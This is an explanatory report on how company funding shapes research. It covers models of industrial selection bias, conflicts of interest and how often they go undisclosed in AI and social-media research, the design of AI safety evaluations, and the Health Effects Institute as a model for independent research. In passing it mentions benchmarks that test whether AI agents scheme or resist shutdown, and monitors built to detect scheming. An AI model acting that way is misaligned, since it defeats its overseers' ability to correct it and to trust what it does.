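Their model has 20 simulated researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the right answer is to leave them alone. In each round, a researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option seems better, looks at colleagues' results and updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Three further rules produce the selection:

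- Methods differ. The success rate that a researcher measures for each option comes from a normal distribution around the true rate, so someone with a flattering method may honestly see the drug work 50% of the time.
- The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per round.
- Researchers occasionally leave. Each newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying researcher k is E_k / ΣE, where E is the number of trials each one runs.

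Even without company money, the simulated researchers reached the right answer less often when their methods varied more. Company funding made this worse, and the effect grew with the amount of funding. When everyone used the same method, the company could not select researchers by method.

### A worked example

Suppose a product is harmful and 100 laboratories each run one study of it. Half use a sensitive design that detects the harm 60% of the time, and half use a weak design that detects it 20% of the time. On average, 30 laboratories using the sensitive design and 10 using the weak one find harm, so 40% of the studies report it.

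In the next round, the company pays each of the 60 laboratories that found nothing to run five studies, while the other 40 run one each.

| Design | Found harm in round 1 | Found nothing in round 1 | Studies in round 2 | Round 2 studies reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 30 | 20 | 30 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 130 | 60% of 130 = 78 |
| Weak | 10 | 40 | 10 × 1 + 40 × 5 = 210 | 20% of 210 = 42 |
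| Total | 40 | 60 | 340 | 120 |

The share of studies reporting harm falls to 120 out of 340 (about 35%). The drop is modest because the company judges each laboratory by a single result, so 20 of the 60 it funds have sensitive designs and missed the harm by chance. If it knew the designs and funded only the 50 weak laboratories, the share would fall to 80 out of 300 (about 27%).

Suppose that all the laboratories then close and 100 new ones copy their designs in proportion to the number of studies each design produced. The sensitive design accounts for 130 of the 340 studies, so about 38 new laboratories adopt it and 62 adopt the weak one. Without any more company money, 35% of their studies would report harm. If the company again multiplies by five the output of laboratories that find no harm, those with the sensitive design run about 99 studies and those with the weak design about 260.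 About 111 of these 359 studies, or 31%, report harm. After ten such generations, almost every laboratory would use the weak design, and close to 20% of studies would report harm.

The example also produces a funding effect. In round 2, the funded laboratories report harm in 100 of their 300 studies (33%), and the unfunded ones in 20 of 40 (50%). The money did not alter any laboratory's chance of detecting the harm, though a reader might suspect that the company had bought results. This difference would vanish if the studies were sorted by design. This is one reason careful comparisons of similar trials can find little effect of funding while the literature as a whole is still skewed.

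### Publicising only the convenient results

A company can also mislead people without paying for any research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models scientists who compare a familiar option that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers run no studies of their own and start out sceptical of the new option. They hear from some of the scientists and from a company that wants them to stay with the familiar option. The company shares every real study in which the new option did badly, and no others.

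Some honest studies will produce misleading results by chance, and the company can use those. If the new option works 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will show it working less than half the time. With 20 scientists, that is about five misleading studies per round. The share falls to about 13% with 100 trials per study and to less than 0.1% with 1,000.

Under many of the settings that Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. They describe the average change in a policymaker's belief in the new option as a tug of war:

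next belief = Y_P × Y_S × current belief

Y_S measures the scientists' influence on policymakers and is always above 1, while Y_P measures the company's influence and is always below 1. If their product is below 1, a long scientific debate helps the company by giving it more time to send out misleading studies. Hiring more scientists can also help the company if each policymaker still listens to the same number of them, because the extra scientists produce more fluke results for the company to publicise.

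The company could instead run its own studies and publish only the convenient ones, in which case many tiny studies would serve it best. But sharing other people's work is cheaper, attracts less suspicion, and works well with industrial selection. In round 2 of the worked example, 220 of the 340 studies found no harm, and a company could send all 220 to a legislator without making a false statement.

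### Other methods, and what they predict for AI

In their work on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues list several more ways companies can shape the evidence without fraud. The last column of this table gives predictions, not findings, about how each one would apply to AI safety.

| Method | Case from social media | Prediction for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Burying internal research | Four Meta employees alleged to Congress that it hid research on children's safety; Meta said any deletions protected minors' privacy | The public learns of harms that are expensive to fix mainly through leaks and lawsuits |
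| Selective publication | Facebook staff published a success against hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper on a failed attempt | Companies publish the safeguards that worked and few that failed |
| Design bias | Twitter measured how fact-checking notes reduced sharing only after the notes appeared, when most sharing had already happened | Benchmarks test short exchanges more than months of use |
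| Selective funding | Google, Facebook and Twitter supported research on nudging users to share less bad content | Grants go to misuse by outsiders more than to harms from companies' own design choices |
| Obstructing independent work | X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month | Outside testing is thinnest for models that run only on company servers |
| Selective access | Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users, but not about the content they saw | Early access goes to evaluators whose methods the company already accepts |

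Meta's own research on content found that eating-disorder-related material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The restriction on the teenage data prevents the four laboratories from checking this, however honest they are.

The evidence on which AI hazards get a benchmark is mixed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks with fixed methods. Such benchmarks suit a company that wants predictable tests, but known risks are also the easiest for anybody to test, and the review did not compare benchmarks by funder.

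*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as persuasion, medical advice or false information. Companies may be steering academics away from these subjects, but academics may also avoid them because the companies hold the data on how people use their products.

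Some subjects that could embarrass companies do have tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts six benchmarks mainly about autonomy and control, including tests of whether AI agents scheme or resist being shut down. It finds none for failures that spread from one agent to another, or for agents that lose their safety instructions when they summarise a long task. These untested failures look more like hard new problems than commercially awkward ones.

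The AI Safety Fund's grants only partly fit the prediction about threat models. The Frontier Model Forum asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, but not on how companies design chatbots to hold users' attention. However, the Forum was set up to deal with severe risks to the public, and one grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, which is a fault in the companies' own products.

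The prediction about early access is the hardest to check. Companies have mostly given deep access to specialist organisations, but they could have chosen these organisations for either their engineering skill or their methods. To find out which, someone would need a list of the evaluators that companies turned down.

Social media research offers a closer test of industrial selection. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in leading journals. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Selection would produce this pattern, but we cannot tell from the data whether companies picked researchers who already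 studied users or drew others towards the subject.

### Which assumptions matter

Industrial selection works only if researchers use different methods and readers don't account for the differences. In Holman and Bruner's model, everyone assumes that all their colleagues measured the same thing. Real scientists argue about methods, and the heart drugs lost their reputation when a trial counted deaths, so the models probably overstate how long a bad method can survive once a decisive test becomes affordable.

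Holman and Bruner also assume that the company knows in advance whose method will suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, thought this assumption might explain the result. They built a model in which the company has to learn from experience which of 100 scientists to fund. The company could still disrupt the consensus, and when methods varied widely it could push the scientists to the wrong conclusion. But in this model the company could fund as many scientists as it liked, which is also unrealistic.

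The share in the worked example keeps falling only because newcomers copy others' methods. AI researchers have reason to copy company methods. In the general AI research that Strauss and colleagues counted, company papers had about 78 citations each and university papers about 22. But citations are only a rough guide to whose methods people adopt.

Selective sharing depends on small studies and small effects, so it may be less of a problem for AI safety than for medicine. A tester can put thousands of questions to a chatbot, which leaves few flukes to publicise. But a large sample does not fix a weak design: a benchmark of 12,000 easy questions does not show how a model handles hard ones. Industrial selection is therefore probably the bigger risk for AI.

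### Whether other money can undo the effect

Public money can make the bias worse if it rewards output. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. The community did worse than before, because company money had helped the researchers the company favoured to qualify. When the agency ignored company-funded trials, the community did much better.

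The same thing happens in the worked example. Suppose a public agency pays for 300 extra studies in round 2. If it gives five to each of the 60 most productive laboratories, the share reporting harm falls slightly, from 35% to 34%. If it gives three to every laboratory, the share rises to 37.5%, still short of the original 40%.

An agency that wants to ignore company-funded work must know which work companies funded. In the social media study, about half of the papers had industry ties that the journals required them to disclose, and fewer than half of those did.

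Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that choosing which research to fund at random made it harder for a company to mislead scientists, though it did not always prevent it. Most real proposals for funding lotteries first remove weak applications. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding*, argues that peer review works better combined with steady basic funding than with a lottery, but the argument is about research productivity, not company bias. Weatherall and colleagues would rather fund a few large studies than many small ones, which would leave companies fewer chance results to share.

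These models include only one company, so they are of little use for predicting the effect of rivals. Companies with the same interests would probably favour the same researchers, and the effects of their funding would add up. Competitors can also expose each other, as when staff at Cohere helped to show how larger developers had benefited from Chatbot Arena's rules. A joint fund loses this check because the companies that pay into it have to agree on what to study, and they are least likely to agree to study a weakness that only some of them have.

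## How widespread are conflicts of interest in AI research, and do they change findings?

Company ties are common in AI research. Researchers probably leave many of them undisclosed, though the best evidence for that comes from research on social media. Companies and universities also differ somewhat in what they study. But nobody seems to have measured whether company money changes the results of AI safety tests, the most important question for the consortia.

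How common conflicts of interest are and whether they change findings are separate questions. A field could have many declared ties that influence nobody, or a few hidden ones that distort an important result.

### How common the ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known early count of computer science professors funded by large technology companies. They searched the websites of the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers.

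The 52% figure holds for the whole group only if the 118 professors whose funding is unknown are similar to the rest. If none of them had company money, the true share would be 29%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. When the Abdallas also counted any past job, internship, consultancy or graduate fellowship, the share rose to 84% of professors with known histories. That definition is very broad, since even a summer internship decades ago would count.

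The Abdallas were particularly worried about professors who write about the ethics of AI. Of those whose funding they could trace, 58% had received company grants or awards, the same share as among all the AI professors. Companies do not seem to have funded ethicists more often than their colleagues at these four universities. The figures are about six years old and come from some of the richest departments in North America.

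*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using a database of the funders each paper acknowledges. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Other researchers cited the company-funded papers much more often. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Two of the study's other statistics are misleading:

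- Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. They divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) An h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method flatters small groups, and there were five times as many papers with other funding. If the h-index grows with the square root of the group's size, an equally small sample of the other papers would score about 8%.
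- They also state that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. In fact they found a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared, so it accounts for less than 2%.

The gap between the median citation counts is still large, but it may reflect quality. A company can choose strong applicants and give them computing power that others lack. Some company papers also introduce tools that other researchers then have to cite, such as Meta's software library PyTorch. Heavily cited papers shape what a field works on, whatever the reason for the citations, but high citation counts are not evidence that the findings are biased.

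Acknowledgements give only a lower bound on company support. Authors forget to mention funders or choose not to, and some papers have nowhere to mention them. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined about 104,000 papers that cite AI models and found that 44% had no funding section or acknowledgement. Papers also usually don't record the use of companies' internal computing power and data. A professor may have no reason to mention a company grant that paid for a different project. The conference sample also left out NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, because the database did not cover it.

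Data that end in 2022 are a poor guide to industry funding today. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, and the data predate the Frontier Model Forum and its fund, which were set up in 2023, and OpenAI's NextGenAI programme, which began in 2025.

Newer studies instead measure the share of papers with at least one author who works for a company, and their results seem to conflict. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on language processing. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. But Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that among computer science papers citing AI models, the share fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025.

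Both findings can be true because the number of papers citing AI models nearly tripled as researchers everywhere began to use them, and most of the newcomers had no company co-author. If the number of computer science papers grew as fast as the whole sample, the yearly number with a company author still rose by about 40%. Company employees are therefore a smaller share of a much larger group of authors, but they still help write over a third of the papers in a field central to chatbots.

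### How often researchers disclose them

Readers can allow for a company employee's affiliation because it appears on the first page of a paper, but a professor's past grant is harder to see. In 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had won its grants or fellowships, while a search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. These figures don't give a disclosure rate, because one is a count of people and the other a count of papers, and a grant winner may have written several papers or none.

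They also found several papers whose authors acknowledged company money and then declared no competing interests. People trying to hide a tie would not do that, so the authors probably thought the money was irrelevant to their work. This suggests that the problem is mostly habit.

The team's 2026 study of social media research measured disclosure more directly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journal's own rules, which go back three years for *Nature* and five for *Science*. About half of the 295 papers had ties, and most of those did not disclose them. Even among the 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

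About a third of the academic editors who judged the papers also had ties, compared with a fifth of the authors. No published paper mentioned an editor's tie. Editors with ties sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, and the researchers found no cases of this among editors without ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. This is the weakest number in the study because it relies on the assumption that 82 reviewers who agreed to be named resemble the anonymous ones, and because it counts a recent joint paper with a Microsoft researcher much like a grant from Meta. Saying that industry influenced 80% of the research would be a much stronger claim.

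The funding count, however, is probably too low. When the researchers compared public records with editors' CVs, the records contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

No equally careful audit of AI safety papers seems to exist. AI has had looser disclosure rules in at least one respect. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main language-processing conferences did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, although journals require the same researchers to do so. Contributors may also not know who is funding their work, as the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath discovered.

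Undisclosed industry ties also occur outside technology research. Mesa's *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments* describes an analysis of 62 trial reports published in two leading medical journals in 2017, which found that 81% of authors failed to disclose payments from industry. Medicine has had disclosure rules for decades, so a rule that nobody checks clearly isn't enough. Philosophers are only now asking for such rules. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) reports that a group petitioned philosophy journals in July 2026 to require disclosure, as more philosophers began to work with companies.

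Some AI researchers disclose more than they have to. A checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers grants, free computing power or model access, past jobs, shares and relatives at AI companies, whether or not the authors think these mattered. The researchers reported that one of them worked for a bank and that a Swiss public grant had paid for about $70 of model use. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the research organisation RAND gave the peer reviewers a full statement of the authors' conflicts and asked them to check whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors' interests.

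### Whether ties change what researchers study

The best comparison of topics in AI research is by employer, not by funder. Strauss and colleagues found that universities and companies both gave little attention to problems in products already in use. They also counted papers on particular subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords such as "phishing" and "hallucinations", and divided the credit for joint papers among the institutions. The rates below are calculated from their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers on generative AI.

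| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 14.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Medical uses | 53 | 14.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 10.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 16 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 7.8 | 24 | 15.7 |

Relative to their total output, companies published about a third as much on misinformation as universities did, but twice as much on errors. This makes commercial sense, because a chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, while false news stories mostly harm other people. The companies published only eight papers on misinformation, which is a small number, but at the universities' rate they would have published about 23.

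The other results fit this explanation less well. Companies and universities paid almost equally little attention to persuasion and addictive design, and neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. *Brainrot* (2026), which compares companies' safety documents with papers at AI conferences, likewise argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked risks. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of company research (16%) than of university research (12%), but companies have a commercial reason for this, since methods that stop a model from misbehaving often make it more useful.

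Comparing researchers by employer probably understates the influence of company money, because many of the university researchers presumably received some. If that funding draws academics towards the topics companies prefer, their work will look more like that of company researchers, though the data cannot show how much.

Changes across the whole field also complicate comparisons over time. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding how models function fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking models, defending them and limiting their abilities rose from 18% to 60%. If a professor took company money in 2022 and then switched to testing chatbots' defences, the money may not explain the switch, because thousands of others were doing the same.

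Company support may also affect which models academics study. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that researchers who acknowledged cloud credits, which companies give out to pay for computing or model use, were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model that anyone can download. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because OpenAI's credits pay for OpenAI's models. The gap also shrank to 1.1 points, which could be chance, when the analysis included only papers with complete data on authors' countries. If the effect is real, it matters for safety research, because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its servers, and then nobody can repeat the tests.

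Microsoft helped pay for this study and OpenAI gave the researchers credits, yet the researchers concluded that public funders should not treat company credits as equivalent to other computing power. One case is weak evidence, but it shows that funded researchers can publish results that the funder would not have chosen.

The strongest objection to treating these patterns as evidence of industry influence is that researchers can gain company ties because of their expertise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with six or more papers on social media in the leading journals almost always had a company tie. Company data and money could help researchers get into top journals, but companies could equally be seeking advice from researchers who are already prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

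Even if companies choose experts for their skill, the tie can still sway those experts afterwards, so their funding matters even when their expertise is a good reason to consult them. But in a field where nearly all the leading researchers have worked with companies, excluding everyone with such ties would leave the least experienced people to judge the evidence.

Researchers' beliefs about AI also vary by employer, and those in industry sometimes take a danger more seriously than academics do. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone from the leading companies was thinking seriously about AI that improves itself in a runaway process, while academics often had barely considered it. Some academics described scepticism as part of academic culture. But a company that sells AI may benefit when people believe the technology is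 extraordinarily powerful, so its researchers' concern about this danger is not clear evidence of independence.

### Whether ties change the results

No published study seems to compare the findings of AI safety tests by who paid for them. The social media study left bias in findings to future work. In medicine, by contrast, researchers estimate that company-funded trials are 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that a product works.

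There are good reasons to expect conflicts of interest to affect findings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) observes that companies may want lenient tests because their own models have to pass them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the case of a firm that sells a developer training data and also evaluates its models. Such a firm has a reason to write tests its client will do well on. Both papers argue from incentives, and neither measures what evaluators did.

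*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates an evaluator that becomes a business, collecting fees from developers and money from funders. One simulated developer gained about eight percentage points of market share on average and spent slightly less of its resources on safety. The simulation shows how a compromised evaluator could affect competition, but its creators chose the budgets and rules, so it cannot show how often real evaluators are compromised.

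The closest thing to a real test of whether conflicts of interest change findings involves AI models that grade other models. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, used a panel of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges. To check whether judges favoured models from their own company, it replaced the judge from the same company as the model being graded with one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and graded 250 samples again. The share of GPT-5.4's behaviour rated safe went from 76.8% to 76.4%, a difference of 0.4 points (confidence interval −1.0 to 1.8), so any favouritism was small. This is reassuring about one technical source of bias, but it is not evidence about human evaluators, who have contracts to renew and laboratories to fund.

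### A study that could settle it

The Belfer Center's collection of 449 evaluation reports would be a good starting point for testing whether conflicts of interest change findings. Researchers would first have to find out who funded each evaluator, using CVs, lists of grants and direct questions, because acknowledgements are so incomplete. They would then compare reports from around the same date that covered the same danger in the same version of a model. Assessors who did not know who the authors or funders were would rate how dangerous each report made the model look.

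They would also have to record what each evaluator could see. Access and funding are hard to separate because companies set the terms for both, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to an employee's. Evaluators like these may find more dangers than a professor with an ordinary account because they can see more. If they also soften their conclusions, the two effects could cancel out, making the funding look harmless.

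The collection may be too small. Suppose that 50% of independent reports are reassuring and that company money multiplies this by 1.27, as in drug trials, giving 63.5%. The number of reports needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.635, the study would need about 207 reports in each group, or 414 in total. The 449 reports would be just enough if half were company-funded and every one had a good match, which is very unlikely. If company money raised the share from 50% to only 55%, the study would need over 1,500 reports in each group.

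Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This removes the effect of differences between researchers that stay the same over time, such as skill. It would also need a comparison group of similar researchers who did not move, to account for changes across the field. The results could still mislead, since someone may take a company job because their views have already changed.

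An experiment would give a clearer answer. A public funder could pick one version of a model, give every team the same access to it, and set up three groups of evaluators:

| Who chooses the teams | Who pays them | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | The ordinary arrangement |
| A lottery among qualified teams | The company | Compared with the row above, the effect of the company's choice |
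| A lottery among qualified teams | The public funder | Compared with the row above, the effect of the company's money |

The remedy depends on whether companies influence evaluators by paying them or by choosing them. If company money makes evaluators more lenient, a public body should pay them. If companies choose evaluators who are already lenient, public money will not help as long as companies still make the choice. Every team would have to register its plan in advance and publish its results, because missing reports could hide the effect.

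The experiment would probably understate the effect of money, because evaluators who know they are being studied will take more care to be impartial, and a single payment creates less loyalty than years of contracts. It would also need a company willing to take part. If anyone can download the model, researchers could run both lottery groups without the developer's permission, but they would still need company money to pay one of them.

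## Which rules have kept company-funded science independent?

The rules with the best record take decisions away from whoever pays for the research. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that funds studies of air pollution, has worked this way since 1980 and has published findings that went against its sponsors' interests. Registering trials in advance has also helped, though researchers often break the registration rules. Rules that only require scientists to declare their funding have done the least, and they can make the scientists' advice worse.

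### How the Health Effects Institute works

HEI grew out of a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that made vehicle companies test the health effects of their exhaust. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly, and used much of their science to defend their own positions. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022) describes how the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed there must be a better way. Greenbaum was HEI's president when he wrote it, so this is the institute's own account.

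The EPA and the vehicle industry have typically each paid about half of HEI's core budget. They help to set its priorities every five years, but then have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing the studies. Three groups do that work:

- The board of directors oversees the institute. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on its members, but the board appoints the two committees below without asking them.
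- The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition.
- The Review Committee, which has different members, examines each finished study and publishes a commentary on it.

Researchers funded by the Health Effects Institute (HEI) may publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a report of every analysis they ran, and HEI publishes it whatever the results. This makes it hard to hide an unwelcome finding. HEI also has access to all the underlying data. It takes no positions on policy.

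The tobacco companies' research council also let respected academics rate its proposals, and its grants still drifted away from cigarettes. HEI is different because it studies the harm itself and is partly funded by a regulator that wants answers about that harm. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen have funded both HEI and EUGT, the German group that commissioned the exhaust tests on monkeys, so the source of the companies' money can't explain why HEI became a respected research funder and EUGT ended in scandal.

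### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

HEI's hardest test came from two studies of fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and other matter from burning fuel. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin. In 1995 researchers working with the American Cancer Society reported on 552,138 people and found a 17% gap in death rates between the most and least polluted cities in their study.

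The EPA relied partly on these studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Critics argued that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking and inactivity, and had measured pollution over too few years. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the original data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis instead, and the American Cancer Society later did the same.

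The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose the people who oversaw and carried out the work. HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts, excluding anyone who had worked on either of the two studies being reanalyzed. The panel checked applicants for conflicts on both sides of the dispute, including advocacy about the new air pollution limits, close work with the Harvard group, and authorship of the EPA's scientific review. From thirteen teams, it chose a Canadian one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

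The data agreement, which everyone signed in March 1998, gave Krewski's team the original records on a secure computer system. The team had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the analysis.

The team began by auditing a sample of the records and repeating the original calculations. It found some errors, including 14 deaths missing from the Six Cities data, but correcting them hardly changed the results. The increase in the death rate was 28% instead of 26% for the Six Cities study, and 18% instead of 17% for the larger one.

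The team then tried to make the link disappear. It added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and the results barely moved. Other tests did weaken the link:

- Cities near each other tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of fine particles.
- Adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, reduced it further.
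- Allowing for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities study cut the estimate substantially, though it remained statistically significant.

The association with death remained in all these tests, and the team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. HEI's reviewers cautioned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have gone too far, and that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

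This is good evidence that HEI's rules worked. Half of its money came from 28 vehicle and engine makers, yet it published a report that largely upheld the science behind limits that industry had disputed. It also published the weaknesses in that science, which the EPA might have preferred to leave out. But car companies did not have the most to lose. The study's findings were costly to power plants that burned fossil fuels, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, so HEI might have faced more pressure if electricity companies had been its main sponsors.

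The reanalysis took about three years and did not end the dispute. Critics kept attacking the Harvard work as "secret science" because the health records stayed private. In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule limiting its use of studies whose data were not public, and a court struck down the final version in 2021.

HEI has kept funding research on the question. In 2022 it published a study of 68.5 million older Americans that found a higher risk of death even at pollution levels the law then allowed, as RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects* describes.

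### HEI's critics and its present state

The main official review of HEI's early years was favourable. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), by GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency, reported that EPA and industry officials thought the research was credible and objective, and that the EPA considered at least 44% of it highly relevant to current policy. HEI had finished only four of its 49 projects by then. GAO also suggested that the EPA and HEI talk more openly so that they could agree on more relevant projects. Researchers who choose projects independently will sometimes choose ones that the regulator doesn't need.

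HEI can also protect only its own research. In 2018 the carmakers' US lobby group was using other industry-funded studies to cast doubt on the link between air pollution and disease, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Several of the group's members were funding HEI at the time. A company can therefore fund an independent institute and still work against its conclusions. HEI's refusal to take policy positions makes this easier, although it also makes HEI harder to dismiss as a campaigner.

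Its biggest present problem is money. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures for years ending in June:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Shortfall for the year | $2.2 million | $2.5 million |

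The EPA's total payments rose, but the increase was for research on oil and gas drilling. HEI's net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million over the two years.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years for the main programme, according to the contracts database HigherGov. It had given $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If the industry's payments stay the same and all go to the main programme, the EPA's share will be about 36% instead of half.

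The EPA's aims have changed as well. HEI lists the EPA's research office as a sponsor, but the agency has broken up that office (E&E News, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*). In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop counting the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). The record of its new award to HEI lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the funding goals.

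Mixed funding works because the funders want different things, so research that pleased one too much would alarm the other. If the regulator comes to share the industry's aims, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) will lose some of that protection, even if each still pays half. HEI's committees still separate the sponsors from the research, and there is no sign so far that its findings have changed.

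### Registration and journal editors' rules

Researchers register a trial by filing its plan in a public database before the first patient joins. The plan names the main outcome, so readers can see if the researchers later swap it for one that looks better. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would publish only registered trials, starting the following year. A 2007 American law required many trials to post their results on the public register, generally within a year of finishing.

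The best evidence that reporting improved comes from antidepressant trials. Erick Turner and colleagues compared what the US drug regulator concluded about company trials with what the companies published. For 12 drugs approved between 1987 and 2002, journals accurately reported only 11% of the trials that the regulator considered unsuccessful. The rest stayed unpublished or appeared as successes. For four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, journals accurately reported seven of 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47%. The published trials exaggerated the older drugs' effects by 0.10 standard deviations and the newer drugs' effects by 0.05. The improvement is large, but the newer drugs had only 15 unsuccessful trials, and registration was not the only change in those years.

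Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a bigger change in large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when the American register opened, 17 reported a benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later did. Successes may also have become rarer because existing treatments were harder to improve on. But the result suggests that academics without a company sponsor also benefited from being free to choose their outcome late.

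Researchers still break these rules often. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials published in 2008 and found that fewer than half had been adequately registered. Of the adequately registered trials, 31% reported a different main outcome from the one registered. Where the effect of the change was clear, it usually favored a statistically significant result.

Journals have also been reluctant to enforce the rules. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked 67 trials as five leading medical journals published them, and found undisclosed changes to the outcomes in 58. They sent the journals a letter about each of these, and the editors published 23.

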